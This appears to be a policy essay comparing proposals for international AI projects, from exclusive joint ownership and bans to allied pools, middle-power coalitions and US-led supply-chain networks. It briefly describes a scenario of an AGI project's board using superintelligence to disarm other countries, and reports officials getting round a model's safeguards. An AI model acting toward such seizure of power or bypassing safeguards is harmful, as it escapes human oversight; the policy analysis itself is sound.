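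Nobody tried exclusive joint ownership of atomic energy, so we cannot know from this history whether it would have made atomic energy less worth fighting over. The history does show how hard it is to persuade rivals to begin. An agreement may never have been possible. The introduction to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, notes that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks carefully without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable.

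In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe looked for lessons from this period. They found that radical plans for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence, but that the support may be fragile or cynical. A government can safely praise a plan it expects its rival to reject. They also concluded that secrecy may do harm, technical experts need political skill, and governments are more likely to muddle through than follow a grand strategy.

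### Versions for AI

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis applied the exclusive approach to AI in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). The consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on such work everywhere else and share the benefits. Others could still build narrow AI systems, much as national laboratories could have run small reactors under the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy. Hausenloy and his co-authors did not try to show that governments would agree to this. Forethought's later proposal for an international project includes a similar ban.

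*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a more gradual route through four institutions. An international agency would harmonise national regulation, and a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty would give states a reason to comply. The United States and its allies would train frontier models together with companies.

| Institution | What it would own or run | What it would license or check | What it would forbid |
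|---|---|---|---|
| National regulators | Nothing | Large training runs, security, data centres and model releases | Training or releases that they judge too risky |
| International AI Agency | Its own testing and inspection | Whether companies and states meet common standards | Nothing directly |
| Secure Chips Agreement | A registry of advanced chips | Who holds the chips | Chip imports by states without approved regulation |
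| Allied public-private partnership | A joint frontier project | Nothing outside the project | Nothing at first, though it would later absorb remaining projects |

In Belfield's scheme, advanced chips replace uranium. Many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Large training runs are also easy to notice. A common threshold for extra scrutiny is 10²⁶ operations, which would take 32,000 chips about three months if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Once the law requires notice of such runs, an unannounced one is a violation whatever the model is for, just as a national uranium mine would have been.

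Controlling chips is less reliable than controlling uranium, however. If a better algorithm halved the computation needed, a secret team could get the same result with 16,000 chips. Belfield accepts that the case for the four institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

Most of the scheme also falls short of exclusive control. National regulators and the international agency would supervise separate programmes, an arrangement that Lilienthal's board considered hopeless by itself. Belfield reasonably replies that AI training needs huge, expensive facilities, that inspectors could do some checks remotely by cryptographic means, and that a state that refused to comply would lose access to new chips. But that state would keep any model it had already trained. The allied partnership would come closer to a single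 project, but Belfield's plan leaves agreements with adversaries to its last phase, and until then China would have at least as much reason to race as before.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wants to ban dangerous AI development without creating a joint project. Its November 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the scale of AI training, stop research towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and track chips to check compliance. People could keep using existing, safe AI applications.

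An exclusive joint project makes secret work less tempting than a halt does, but it makes breakout more tempting unless the other members have usable copies too. Suppose the best legal system outside a joint project scores 100 on some scale of capability. Under a halt, a secret team that reaches 120 has the best system in the world. If an exclusive joint project has already reached 150, the same team is still well behind. But a member that seized the project would have a system at 150 while everyone else had 100, whereas under a halt there is no such system to seize.

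### Who gives up what first

Any exclusive scheme has to close several national programmes, and some country will be exposed during the transition. In 1946 the Americans planned to give up their strongest assets last. The Authority would start with raw materials, and the United States would release its knowledge in stages. Negotiators would receive general theory first. The Authority would get most of the remaining science when it was founded, industrial know-how when it was ready to build plants, and the design of the bomb last. Acheson's committee estimated that the first release might save a capable rival up to a year of a five-year programme. If the plan broke down halfway, the United States would still have plants on its soil and, as Barnard and colleagues pointed out, would be in a favourable position.

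For the Soviet Union, this meant admitting foreign geologists and giving up its own programme while the United States still had the bomb. Under the sequence Gromyko proposed, the United States would have been exposed instead, because it would have destroyed its bombs before it could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building any.

The board replied that the timetable would affect whether governments accepted the plan, but not whether it worked once they had. This is little reassurance, because governments did not accept the plan. The board also suggested making some steps conditional on earlier ones. For instance, the Authority might have to certify that it controlled the raw materials before taking on certain other functions. Small, conditional steps limit what either side can lose at once, though the leader stays ahead until the process is complete.

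By the same reasoning, an AI agreement would begin with oversight of chips and leave the sharing of weights until last. If talks collapse, a government can take back full control of the data centres on its soil, but it cannot take back weights it has shared. States would also benefit early under Belfield's plan, because they could import advanced chips once they had an approved system of regulation. This should appeal to countries that need those imports, but it offers much less to the United States, given its lead in compute.

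### The power of the only project

A successful ban would leave the joint project without competitors. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how the first project to build AGI, or AI with roughly human-level general abilities, might become a world government in practice. The project has to decide whose instructions its system follows, and the most obvious arrangement gives its board the final say. If the system then speeds up AI research enough to produce superintelligence quickly, the board might be able to automate almost the whole economy, raise an army and disarm every other country without bloodshed. Forethought calls this speculative, and its likelihood depends on how fast AI advances, how long that progress lasts and whether the project needs outside help.

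International ownership could make a joint AI project harder to stop. A government can take over a company on its territory, and other countries might restrain a single government by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. But a coalition of governments could own the whole chip supply chain and face fewer powerful opponents. A ban on outside work would also remove any competing laboratory that might otherwise catch up.

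Forethought still prefers a project with several governments, because if one of them turns authoritarian the others can oppose it. Forethought would give each country a fixed, weighted vote, so none could take control by creating a vast population of digital citizens. It would also make the arrangement temporary, with a date for renegotiation, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Forethought holds these views only weakly and published them as work in progress.

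Lilienthal's board tried to limit the Authority's power by keeping its monopoly narrow. National and private laboratories would do much of the research. A United Nations body would also oversee the Authority, roughly as Congress oversees American agencies. Keeping a monopoly narrow is harder with AI, because the most dangerous general-purpose system may also be the most useful one. Leaving medicine and engineering to narrow AI would limit an international project's power only if narrow AI were nearly as good as general-purpose AI in those fields.

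Deciding who should join is harder. Forethought wants a coalition of democracies to govern the project, partly because it doubts that the United States would share so much power with the whole world. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people considered rule by a strong leader or the military a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. Finally, it argues that going from one ruler to representing a hundred million people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more.

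That calculation measures how many people have a say, but a ban also depends on which governments accept it. China, the country most able to build a competing system, is outside the democratic coalition. Forethought recognises that outsiders who fear a world government might steal model weights, cut corners on safety or launch strikes. It therefore recommends giving them large benefits and credible reassurances that the project will not later violate their sovereignty. It does not explain how a project able to disarm everyone could make such a promise credible.

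Lilienthal's board would have offered the Soviet Union reactors on its own territory as insurance in case the Authority failed. The closest equivalent for AI would be data centres in China with a usable copy of the joint model, which would give an authoritarian government much of the power that Forethought wants to keep from it.

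## The view that allies should pool to gain strength and standing

Some writers now recommend that friendly states pool their AI chips, money and researchers because together these states would hold more strategic value than they do separately. This is nearly the opposite of Monnet's reason for pooling French and German coal and steel, which was to stop either country from using them to threaten the other. The AI project these writers propose would be an allied project, meaning one that excludes the members' main rival. Its founders would judge it a success if it made them richer, better armed and harder to bully, and they would welcome any prestige it brought.

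In one version of this view, the United States leads its allies. In the other, countries that are afraid of depending on the United States join together.

### Why Washington shared its satellites

The American-led version is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that owned and ran the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, explains why the United States chose to share a technology in which it was well ahead.

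The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first man in space in April 1961. Two days after that flight, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. The United States was behind in most areas but ahead in communications satellites, so a global network looked like a fairly quick victory. American officials also hoped that bringing satellites to developing countries would keep those countries from becoming communist, spread American culture and loosen their economic ties to former colonial powers.

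A purely American network would have served these aims badly. Washington wanted to win other countries over, and imposing a system on them would have made that harder. It also needed their permission for ground stations. The likely alternative was a private network built by AT&T, the telephone company that handled almost all international calls from the United States. AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. It was also developing lower-orbit satellites that needed expensive ground stations, while the armed forces preferred satellites in high orbits that could work with simple and perhaps portable stations.

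The United States shared communications satellites because they were strategically important. Sharing a strategically important technology makes more sense for a network than for a weapon, since every country that joined a network under American leadership added to American influence.

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc instead. The Americans brought in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. They kept the talks away from the United Nations, where the Soviet Union might have caused delays and developing countries would probably have asked for one vote each. The partners signed an interim agreement in August 1964, two years after Congress had authorised the project.

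Negotiators allotted votes by each country's expected use of the system, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. Long-distance domestic calls also counted, so calls to Hawaii and Guam raised the American share. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. New members could reduce this share, but never below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without American consent.

For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed allies with a further 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed the support of at least one European government. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. So the Europeans could delay a launch, but could not stop it if the other three allies sided with the United States. In practice,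 most decisions were unanimous.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. A permanent agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and transferred management from COMSAT, a private American company, to Intelsat itself. The Americans had expected to lose influence at this stage, and had accepted that in exchange for controlling the early decisions, such as which kind of satellite to build.

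The Soviet Union launched a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Most long-distance Soviet communications were domestic, so Moscow had little need of an international network. Intelsat's lead over Intersputnik therefore does not prove that an allied pool can beat a determined competitor. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables did Intelsat more damage. Rich countries lost interest in it as they gained alternatives, and the end of the Cold War removed much of Washington's original motive for supporting it. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

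Hadshar and MacAskill call Intelsat a proof of concept for building a commercially and strategically important technology together. That seems fair for the commercial part, but the members left the parts with the most military use out of the pool. The US government kept control of its launchers, which could also be used to deliver nuclear weapons. Armed forces set up their own classified satellites, and American rules on arms exports made it hard for Intelsat to learn from them.

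Governments can't easily divide frontier AI in this way, because a model that finds security flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's. Forethought accepts that military uses would make an AI version harder to agree on. One suggestion is to limit membership to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Another is to monitor the shared models to prevent military use. Monitoring might reassure outsiders, but members would give up some of the strength they joined to gain.

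### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill drew on this history to draft a treaty in January 2026. Under his proposal for Forethought, the founders would be the Five Eyes countries and four countries that are essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, even though it makes the most advanced chips, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join. MacAskill assumes the United States would not accept China as a founder, but China could buy a share later.

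Members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations only if the project approved and could check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. A run of this size would take about 320,000 chips three months, by the arithmetic used earlier for 10²⁶ operations. The limit could change as algorithms improve.

A country that stayed outside would be "in good standing" if it verifiably kept to the same limit and did not attack members. It would have restricted access and some equity, and would keep the right to trade in products made with AI. A country that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade. Full members would have votes, profits in proportion to their investment and the right to buy the best chips.

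For major decisions, the main text of the proposal requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders as well as two-thirds of the votes, but the draft treaty in its appendix requires only the votes. The United States would have 52% of the votes and need almost 15 more percentage points, while the other eight founders would have exactly 15 between them. Under the draft treaty, the United States could get the votes it needed from countries that had bought some of the remaining shares, and overrule all eight. Under the main text, it would also need the consent of at least five of them. Under either version, the allies could never pass a major decision against the United States.

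MacAskill openly presents the plan as a way for the United States to entrench its dominance in AI. The United States would also get money, researchers and a secure supply of chips from its allies. The allies could press it to join by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment or to sell that equipment to China. The United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because no other firms can currently replace TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, or ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. This gives the allies more bargaining power, although they may then hold out for better terms and slow the talks.

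The allies would still have good reason to fear domination. Intelsat's smaller members could accept a weak position in 1964 because everyone expected the American lead to shrink before the permanent agreement. MacAskill's draft also provides for permanent arrangements, by 2045 or five years after the project achieves AGI, whichever comes first. But five years with AGI might enlarge the American lead, and the allies could then have to renegotiate from a weaker position than they started in. To protect themselves, they would need to hold powers from the beginning, such as the proposed kill switches and encrypted weights divided among the founders.

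### Losing access in 2026

Two disputes in 2026 showed how quickly American decisions could affect foreign users. On 9 June, the American developer Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Three days later, it announced that the US government had ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), it could not verify users' nationality in real time.

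The Commerce Department issued the order after officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written support for its position. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

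Foreign users therefore lost two models for less than three weeks, as did American users, and Anthropic said its older models remained available. The policy researcher Anton Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argued that the government had been worried about cybersecurity at home and had hardly considered its allies. But a hospital in Paris that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it whatever the government's motive. The episode was also the first known case of the United States using export controls against a particular frontier model, so governments could no longer treat the danger of losing access as hypothetical.

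If a similar order applied to an American-led project, its Dutch and Japanese researchers might have to stop work in the American data centres. To prevent this, a treaty would have to protect them from American export law, and Congress and the president would have to accept that limit on the law.

The second dispute was about safety testing. Britain's AI Security Institute normally tests leading models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the institute early access to Mythos 5.1. The institute's director wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them.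 A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The White House had reversed its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters summarised in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* adds that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan says a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

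The British case was milder than the Fable 5 order, because it concerned a request about early testing and the institute had been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. It still counts against the view that a close alliance guarantees access, since Britain is one of Washington's closest intelligence partners.

### Projects without the United States

Several groups have proposed that middle powers, countries with considerable resources but far less AI than the United States or China, should pool what they have. Abecassis and colleagues propose this in their blueprint, as do Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) in *Airbus for AI*. Leicht and Brookings, a Washington think tank, also describe possible projects.

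| Proposal | Likely first members | What they would share | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | Countries with strong AI research outside the United States and China | Computing power, researchers, data and large training runs | Frontier models that nobody can withdraw |
| Tan and colleagues | Two to four national laboratories or companies | Basic model training, computing power and a common product | A public competitor to private AI companies |
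| Brookings | Europe, Japan and South Korea | Computing power, selected models, testing and government purchasing | Enough capacity to have a choice of supplier |
| Leicht | The European Union, Canada and Australia | One large company with government backing | A frontier model of their own |

Pooling makes economic sense because training a model costs the same however many people use it, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. If ten countries evenly split the $6.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for the leading training run of 2028, each would pay $660 million. Each could pay for the computing power its own citizens used.

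Abecassis and colleagues also think that the researchers a partnership would need exist. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 either come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. But the count includes people who left their home countries long ago, and a partnership would have to persuade many of them to return. Citations are an imperfect guide to who can train a frontier model today.

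*Airbus for AI* is inspired by the European aircraft maker. In the late 1960s, several European countries had aerospace industries too small to compete with Boeing. France and Germany, later joined by Britain and Spain, combined theirs and divided the work, with Britain making wings and Spain making tail sections. Tan and colleagues propose a similar "Public AI Company" for middle powers. The partners would train basic models together, and each country would adapt them to its own language and run them in its own data centres.

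Tan and colleagues would start with a small trial. They think ten people could build a first product from existing open models in three months, using about $150,000 of computing time. This would test whether the laboratories could work together and whether anyone wanted the product. Demand is a concern, since the chatbot made by the French AI company Mistral had less than 4% of the market in France in July 2025. But governments would learn very little from a successful trial about whether the proposed company could catch up with the frontier.

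Brookings thinks middle powers should mostly avoid that contest. It recommends AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids, where Japan, South Korea and Europe have industrial experience and valuable data. Because China is strong in robotics, it advises the partners to concentrate on systems whose buyers care more about security and legal control than about price. It also thinks they should adapt an American or Chinese model where they can do so safely, rather than build their own for symbolic reasons. Brookings would therefore have them give up some prestige to get more bargaining power.

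Governments could help by promising to buy the shared AI systems. Public authorities in the European Union spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. Spending a small part of this on the systems could give the project reliable income without new taxes or common borrowing, though international procurement rules limit how far governments can favour particular suppliers.

Abecassis and colleagues disagree with Leicht about whether a project that falls short of the frontier would be worth having. Abecassis and colleagues argue that even such a project would attract researchers, collect good data and build useful infrastructure. Leicht thinks a second-best general-purpose model would be nearly useless as insurance. In Leicht's view, if the United States restricts its best models and those models determine who wins economic and military contests, being a few months behind is no protection.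 If it does not restrict them, importing them is cheaper than building one.

Leicht's argument is strong where a weaker model loses to a stronger one, as it might in a cyberattack. It is less convincing for a tax office or a hospital, which needs a system that works and that nobody abroad can switch off. Abecassis and colleagues concede part of his point by saying that only a partnership with competitive frontier models would reduce its members' vulnerability to dependency and weakness.

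### What the money would buy

Leicht estimates that reaching the frontier might cost $500 billion over four years. He warns that his figures for chips and data centres could be off by a lot and claims only that they are the right order of magnitude.

| Item in Leicht's estimate | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and their data centres | 275–300 |
| Rented and requisitioned computing power until these open | 25 |
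| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Foreign AI agents for early research | 3 |
| Payments to keep public support | 80 |

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has estimated that a "CERN for AI", a European laboratory for trustworthy AI, would cost €30–35 billion over three years. At the exchange rate Brookings uses, that is $35–41 billion, or about $12–14 billion a year. Leicht's project would cost $125 billion a year, roughly ten times as much.

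The smaller budget could pay for a serious research laboratory, but probably not for one that kept up with the frontier year after year. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading computing cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026, $10.8 billion in 2027 and $20.6 billion in 2028. Buying one in each of those years would use up about $37 billion, nearly all of the smaller budget, before the laboratory paid its staff. These projections may be low, because Abecassis and colleagues expect the leading training run to cost about $1.15 billion in 2026, while Anthropic's chief executive had predicted $5–10 billion.

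Leicht's larger budget would pay for the experiments behind a frontier model and the AI agents that now do much of a laboratory's work. It also sets aside $80 billion for public support, including electricity subsidies and payments to regions with data centres, which Leicht calls bribes. He thinks the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of its launch if all goes well.

Abecassis and colleagues hope to spend less by choosing research directions carefully. They point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Mistral, which built models somewhat below the frontier for much less money. Leicht replies that the low cost figures for Chinese models cover only the final training run, not the experiments that made it possible. He is probably right that governments should not base their budgets on those figures. Better methods could still make the project cheaper, but a government cannot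 count on its researchers finding them before its competitors do.

Europe's record so far gives little reason to expect spending on Leicht's scale. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues expected Europe to have five AI data centres with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. But the European Commission opened its tender for these "gigafactories" only on 30 July 2026, and Brookings does not expect the first to operate until about mid-2028. The tender offers up to €10 billion in public money. Leicht himself doubts that governments will ever pay for his project, and says some readers will take his plan as proof that it could never work.

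### Keeping the members together

The United States could break up a coalition of middle powers by making separate offers to its members. Leicht imagines it offering Britain large data centres and an exemption from export controls. He also doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they need American security guarantees. In October, Britain regained early access to American models through its own talks with Washington, and a government that can get access on its own has less reason to pay for a joint project.

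To discourage members from leaving, Leicht proposes making them commit money they cannot take back. Suppose a country has invested $10 billion and expects its share of the project to be worth $15 billion. If it could leave with its investment, an American offer worth more than $5 billion would tempt it away. If it had to forfeit the investment, the offer would have to be worth more than $15 billion. This rule also makes joining riskier, so cautious finance ministers may refuse to sign.

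Washington could also use threats. Brookings lists tighter conditions on chip exports and pressure through security relationships. It also describes a draft US State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, to the 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI. The draft would bar members of Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, from also belonging to "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with it. The apparent target was a new Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could cover a coalition of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

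All the proposed projects without the United States would still depend on American chips for years. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings recommends building on, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Leicht proposes that if Washington blocked chip sales to the coalition, the coalition would respond by withholding the machines and materials that Nvidia and its manufacturers need. This threat would give Nvidia a strong reason to lobby for the sales to continue.

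Brookings advises against using supply chains as weapons, because this would provoke the confrontation the coalition wants to avoid. Washington could retaliate, since American rules already cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. Leicht's threat might work once, if all the members supported it. But the members with the most leverage would also lose the most, and Washington would have a strong reason to offer them a separate deal.

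Members of a coalition without the United States would still struggle for control, arguing over who hosted the data centres and whose company led the project. Gaia-X, a European scheme for shared cloud computing, spent years on standards and national pilot projects without producing a serious competitor to the American companies. Brookings proposes requiring a supermajority for major spending decisions and leaving technical ones to specialists, so that no country could dominate or obstruct the others. Tan and colleagues would avoid permanent national quotas for the work. Such rules would help, but the countries that contribute most will expect something in return.

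### The rival outside

An allied pool strengthens its members but gives their rival no share, so the rival may respond by working faster. MacAskill lists this as a drawback of his plan, which is less likely to include China than a project led by the United Nations and so could lead to racing or conflict. He also wants the project to run training jobs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner because it would give the project a large enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments.

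A project 12 months ahead could pause for six months to investigate a safety problem and still be in front. If the rival had responded to the project by halving the gap, the same pause would use up the whole lead. So the safety argument depends on how China reacts, particularly on whether it would accept the benefits of good standing as a substitute for its own frontier programme.

A successful project without the United States would create a different problem by adding a third competitor to the two already at the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible partnership would improve behaviour elsewhere, because companies would have to compete with it for researchers who care about safety. That might influence some employers, but the partnership's members would be joining because they feared falling behind, and they would be as tempted to hurry as everyone else.

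## The view that national leads and alliances are safer than shared ownership

Critics of pooling argue that sharing frontier AI with a rival means arming a country one may someday have to fight. They want the United States to stay ahead of China, with allies helping by hosting data centres, supplying parts and buying American systems. These countries would work closely together without having to jointly own a laboratory or a model.

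### Why a state may refuse a deal that benefits it

Much of the theory behind this objection comes from the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz. According to *Reckless States and Realism*, an essay on the website of the political scientist John Mearsheimer, Waltz assumed that states are the main actors in world politics, with no authority above them, and that their main aim is to survive. A state under attack therefore can't count on rescue and has to look after itself, a condition known as self-help. Waltz concluded that states will try to be somewhat more powerful than their potential rivals, because this gives them the best chance of surviving, though no guarantee.

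Joseph Grieco applied this reasoning to cooperation in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco, 1988). He was answering scholars who accepted that there is no authority above states but thought international institutions could still help them cooperate. These scholars saw cheating as the main obstacle. Grieco agreed that cheating matters, but argued that states also worry about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with their partner. Even if both partners keep every promise, one may come out stronger and later use its strength against the other.

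Mitrany and Haas belonged to earlier schools of these scholars' liberal tradition. Haas had written that West European governments no longer argued over "the slice of the pie to go to each", but over how to make the pie bigger. Grieco thought that governments could not stop caring about the size of each slice as long as a partner might one day attack them.

Suppose country A has 100 units of power and country B has 80. A joint project would add 20 units to A and 50 to B. Both would be stronger, but B would overtake A by 130 to 120. A's view of the deal can be written as:

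value to A = A's gain − k × (B's gain − A's gain)

Here k stands for how much A fears B. If k is 0, the deal is worth 20 to A, so A accepts. If k is 1, the deal is worth 20 − 30 = −10, and A refuses even though it would gain from the project. A refuses whenever k is above two-thirds.

B could try to save the deal by giving A 5 of the 50 units it would gain. A would then gain 25 and B 45, so with k at 1 the deal would be worth 5 to A. But both countries would end up with 125 units, and A would lose its lead. If A wanted to remain somewhat more powerful than B, as Waltz expected, it would ask for more.

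Countries are less afraid that a partner will gain more from cooperation when there are many powers, because a country that refuses to cooperate with one of them falls behind all those that do. Only two countries lead at the frontier of AI, so this fear of relative gains should be close to its strongest.

### What a joint laboratory would give away

Goldstein and Salib want a joint laboratory to put the United States and China on an equal footing. To join, the United States would have to accept about the same share of inference compute as China, although it has roughly five to seven times as much AI compute.

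Shared ownership would also have the United States give China access to AI chips, which China finds hardest to get elsewhere. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, estimates that China's AI chip production was 1–4% of American production in 2025 and expects it to be 1–2% in 2026. China's strengths are electricity, with nearly two and a half times as much generation as the United States, and a larger annual supply of new PhDs in science and engineering. The United States could get both from its allies, while China has no comparable group of allies that make advanced chips.

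Some of the transfer would be permanent, because the engineers would keep what they had learned. An American laboratory that was 12 months ahead when the project began would have a smaller lead when it ended. American engineers would also learn from their Chinese colleagues, but probably less if they started ahead.

Nobody could force either government to honor the agreement, and both would have strong reasons to break any rule against military use. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, lists uses of frontier AI that each country would find threatening in the other's hands, such as finding unknown software flaws for cyberattacks, recruiting spies through highly persuasive messages and disrupting enemy AI systems. He doubts that either country will give up these abilities.

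Werbach still expects the two governments to have some shared interests. In late 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that only humans should be able to launch a nuclear strike. Opponents of pooling can easily support such an agreement, because it reduces a danger to both countries without making either more capable.

### The case for a democratic lead

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries that host AI's computing power will decide who may use it and under what rules, and they want those countries to be democracies. One of their reasons is that AI could make dictators less dependent on workers and make it cheaper to watch and suppress everybody. Dictators have traditionally needed skilled workers, who may demand rights, and strong armies, which may turn against them.

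They also worry about accidents. They blame disasters such as Chernobyl and the drying up of the Aral Sea on systems in which officials suppressed dissent and did not want to report bad news, and they expect authoritarian governments to develop AI in much the same way. This is a good reason to worry about a secret Chinese programme, but a weaker argument against a joint laboratory, where American staff would be more likely to notice a problem than they would from outside.

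Finally, they think that a close race would push democracies to cut corners on safety, while a clear lead would leave time for proper oversight. They believe democracies need to stay ahead in AI, though they don't need a monopoly on it. But even a lead of years over China would do nothing about the pressure American companies put on each other to rush.

Much of *The Compute Coalition* is about how to keep the lead. It models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries and finds that speed matters most. Such a data centre in the US would be worth about $10 billion over its lifetime. Opening it a year late would cut that by $543 million, compared with $441 million if electricity prices doubled and $338 million if typical state tax breaks disappeared.

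A project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The United States ranks second of the ten countries, but one more year of delay would drop it to fifth. These rankings are rough because confidence in the timelines for countries other than the United States is only moderate to low.

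They conclude that governments should spend less on subsidies and put more effort into permits and grid connections. Projects that use clean energy or pay for grid upgrades could go to the front of the queue. Data centres could also agree to draw less power when the grid is under strain. They cite an International Energy Agency estimate that cutting demand just 1% of the time would let the United States and the European Union fit in about 110 gigawatts of new data centres.

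Phillips-Robins and colleagues don't think the United States can build enough data centres by itself. Local opposition to them is growing, some foreign customers need computing power nearby, and privacy laws require some data to stay in the country. Together, the United States, its allies and India generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone, which would put them ahead of China.

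They therefore propose a loose network of democracies without a formal international organisation. Its members would approve each other's investments faster, invest together in critical minerals, do joint research on AI safety, and adopt common rules for transparency and incident reporting. Members might also get better access to advanced chips than other countries. The Biden administration tried something similar with its "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into tiers, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues would rather negotiate the terms with allies than impose them.

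### Pax Silica and the cost of leaving

The US government has started to organise such a network, the Pax Silica supply-chain coalition, which the White House and the State Department announced in early December 2025. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post welcomed it as a chance for Israel to turn its talk of shared values with Washington into a firm alliance built on supply chains.

Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser on China, makes the most hopeful case for Pax Silica in *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026). No country makes everything AI needs. The United States designs the best chips, but American laboratories depend on Taiwan for manufacturing, South Korea for memory, the Netherlands for lithography machines and Japan for specialist chemicals. Fifteen countries had signed the Pax Silica declaration by June 2026, and Taiwan had endorsed its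 principles through a separate arrangement.

Fedasiuk argues that a country which builds its digital systems on American chips, cloud services and models will find it hard to switch away from them for decades. Suppose a Chinese supplier offers to run a government's AI services for $50 million a year less than the American one. If moving the data, rewriting the software and retraining the staff would cost $400 million, the government would need eight years to recover that cost, so it would be tied to the United States without owning any part of an American laboratory.

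He knows that trade has often failed to keep the peace, but he argues that countries will find it harder to withdraw from AI than from ordinary commodity trade because AI is a single huge engineering project that will take decades. His best example is that Israel and Qatar joined Pax Silica within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, after diplomats had struggled for decades to bring them together.

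But Israel and Qatar made few commitments to each other by joining the same American coalition, and it is too early to tell whether they will quarrel less. The coalition's flagship chip factory in Israel was still being planned in June. The ties are also less equal than those Monnet wanted. In the coal and steel pool, French and German officials could each object to the other country's actions. A country that only buys American AI has no such power over Washington, though the Dutch and the Japanese have some because they supply essential machines and materials.

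### The official positions

The American government's AI Action Plan of summer 2025 is subtitled "Winning the Race" and promises that victory will bring "a new golden age of human flourishing". Werbach contrasts this with the Biden administration, which saw AI as a race that a country could lead but not necessarily win. Biden's officials tried to slow China down while also working on the risks that both countries faced. Werbach describes the Trump administration as believing that the race has a finish line and that the winner will dominate the world. On that view, sharing the technology with the runner-up makes little sense.

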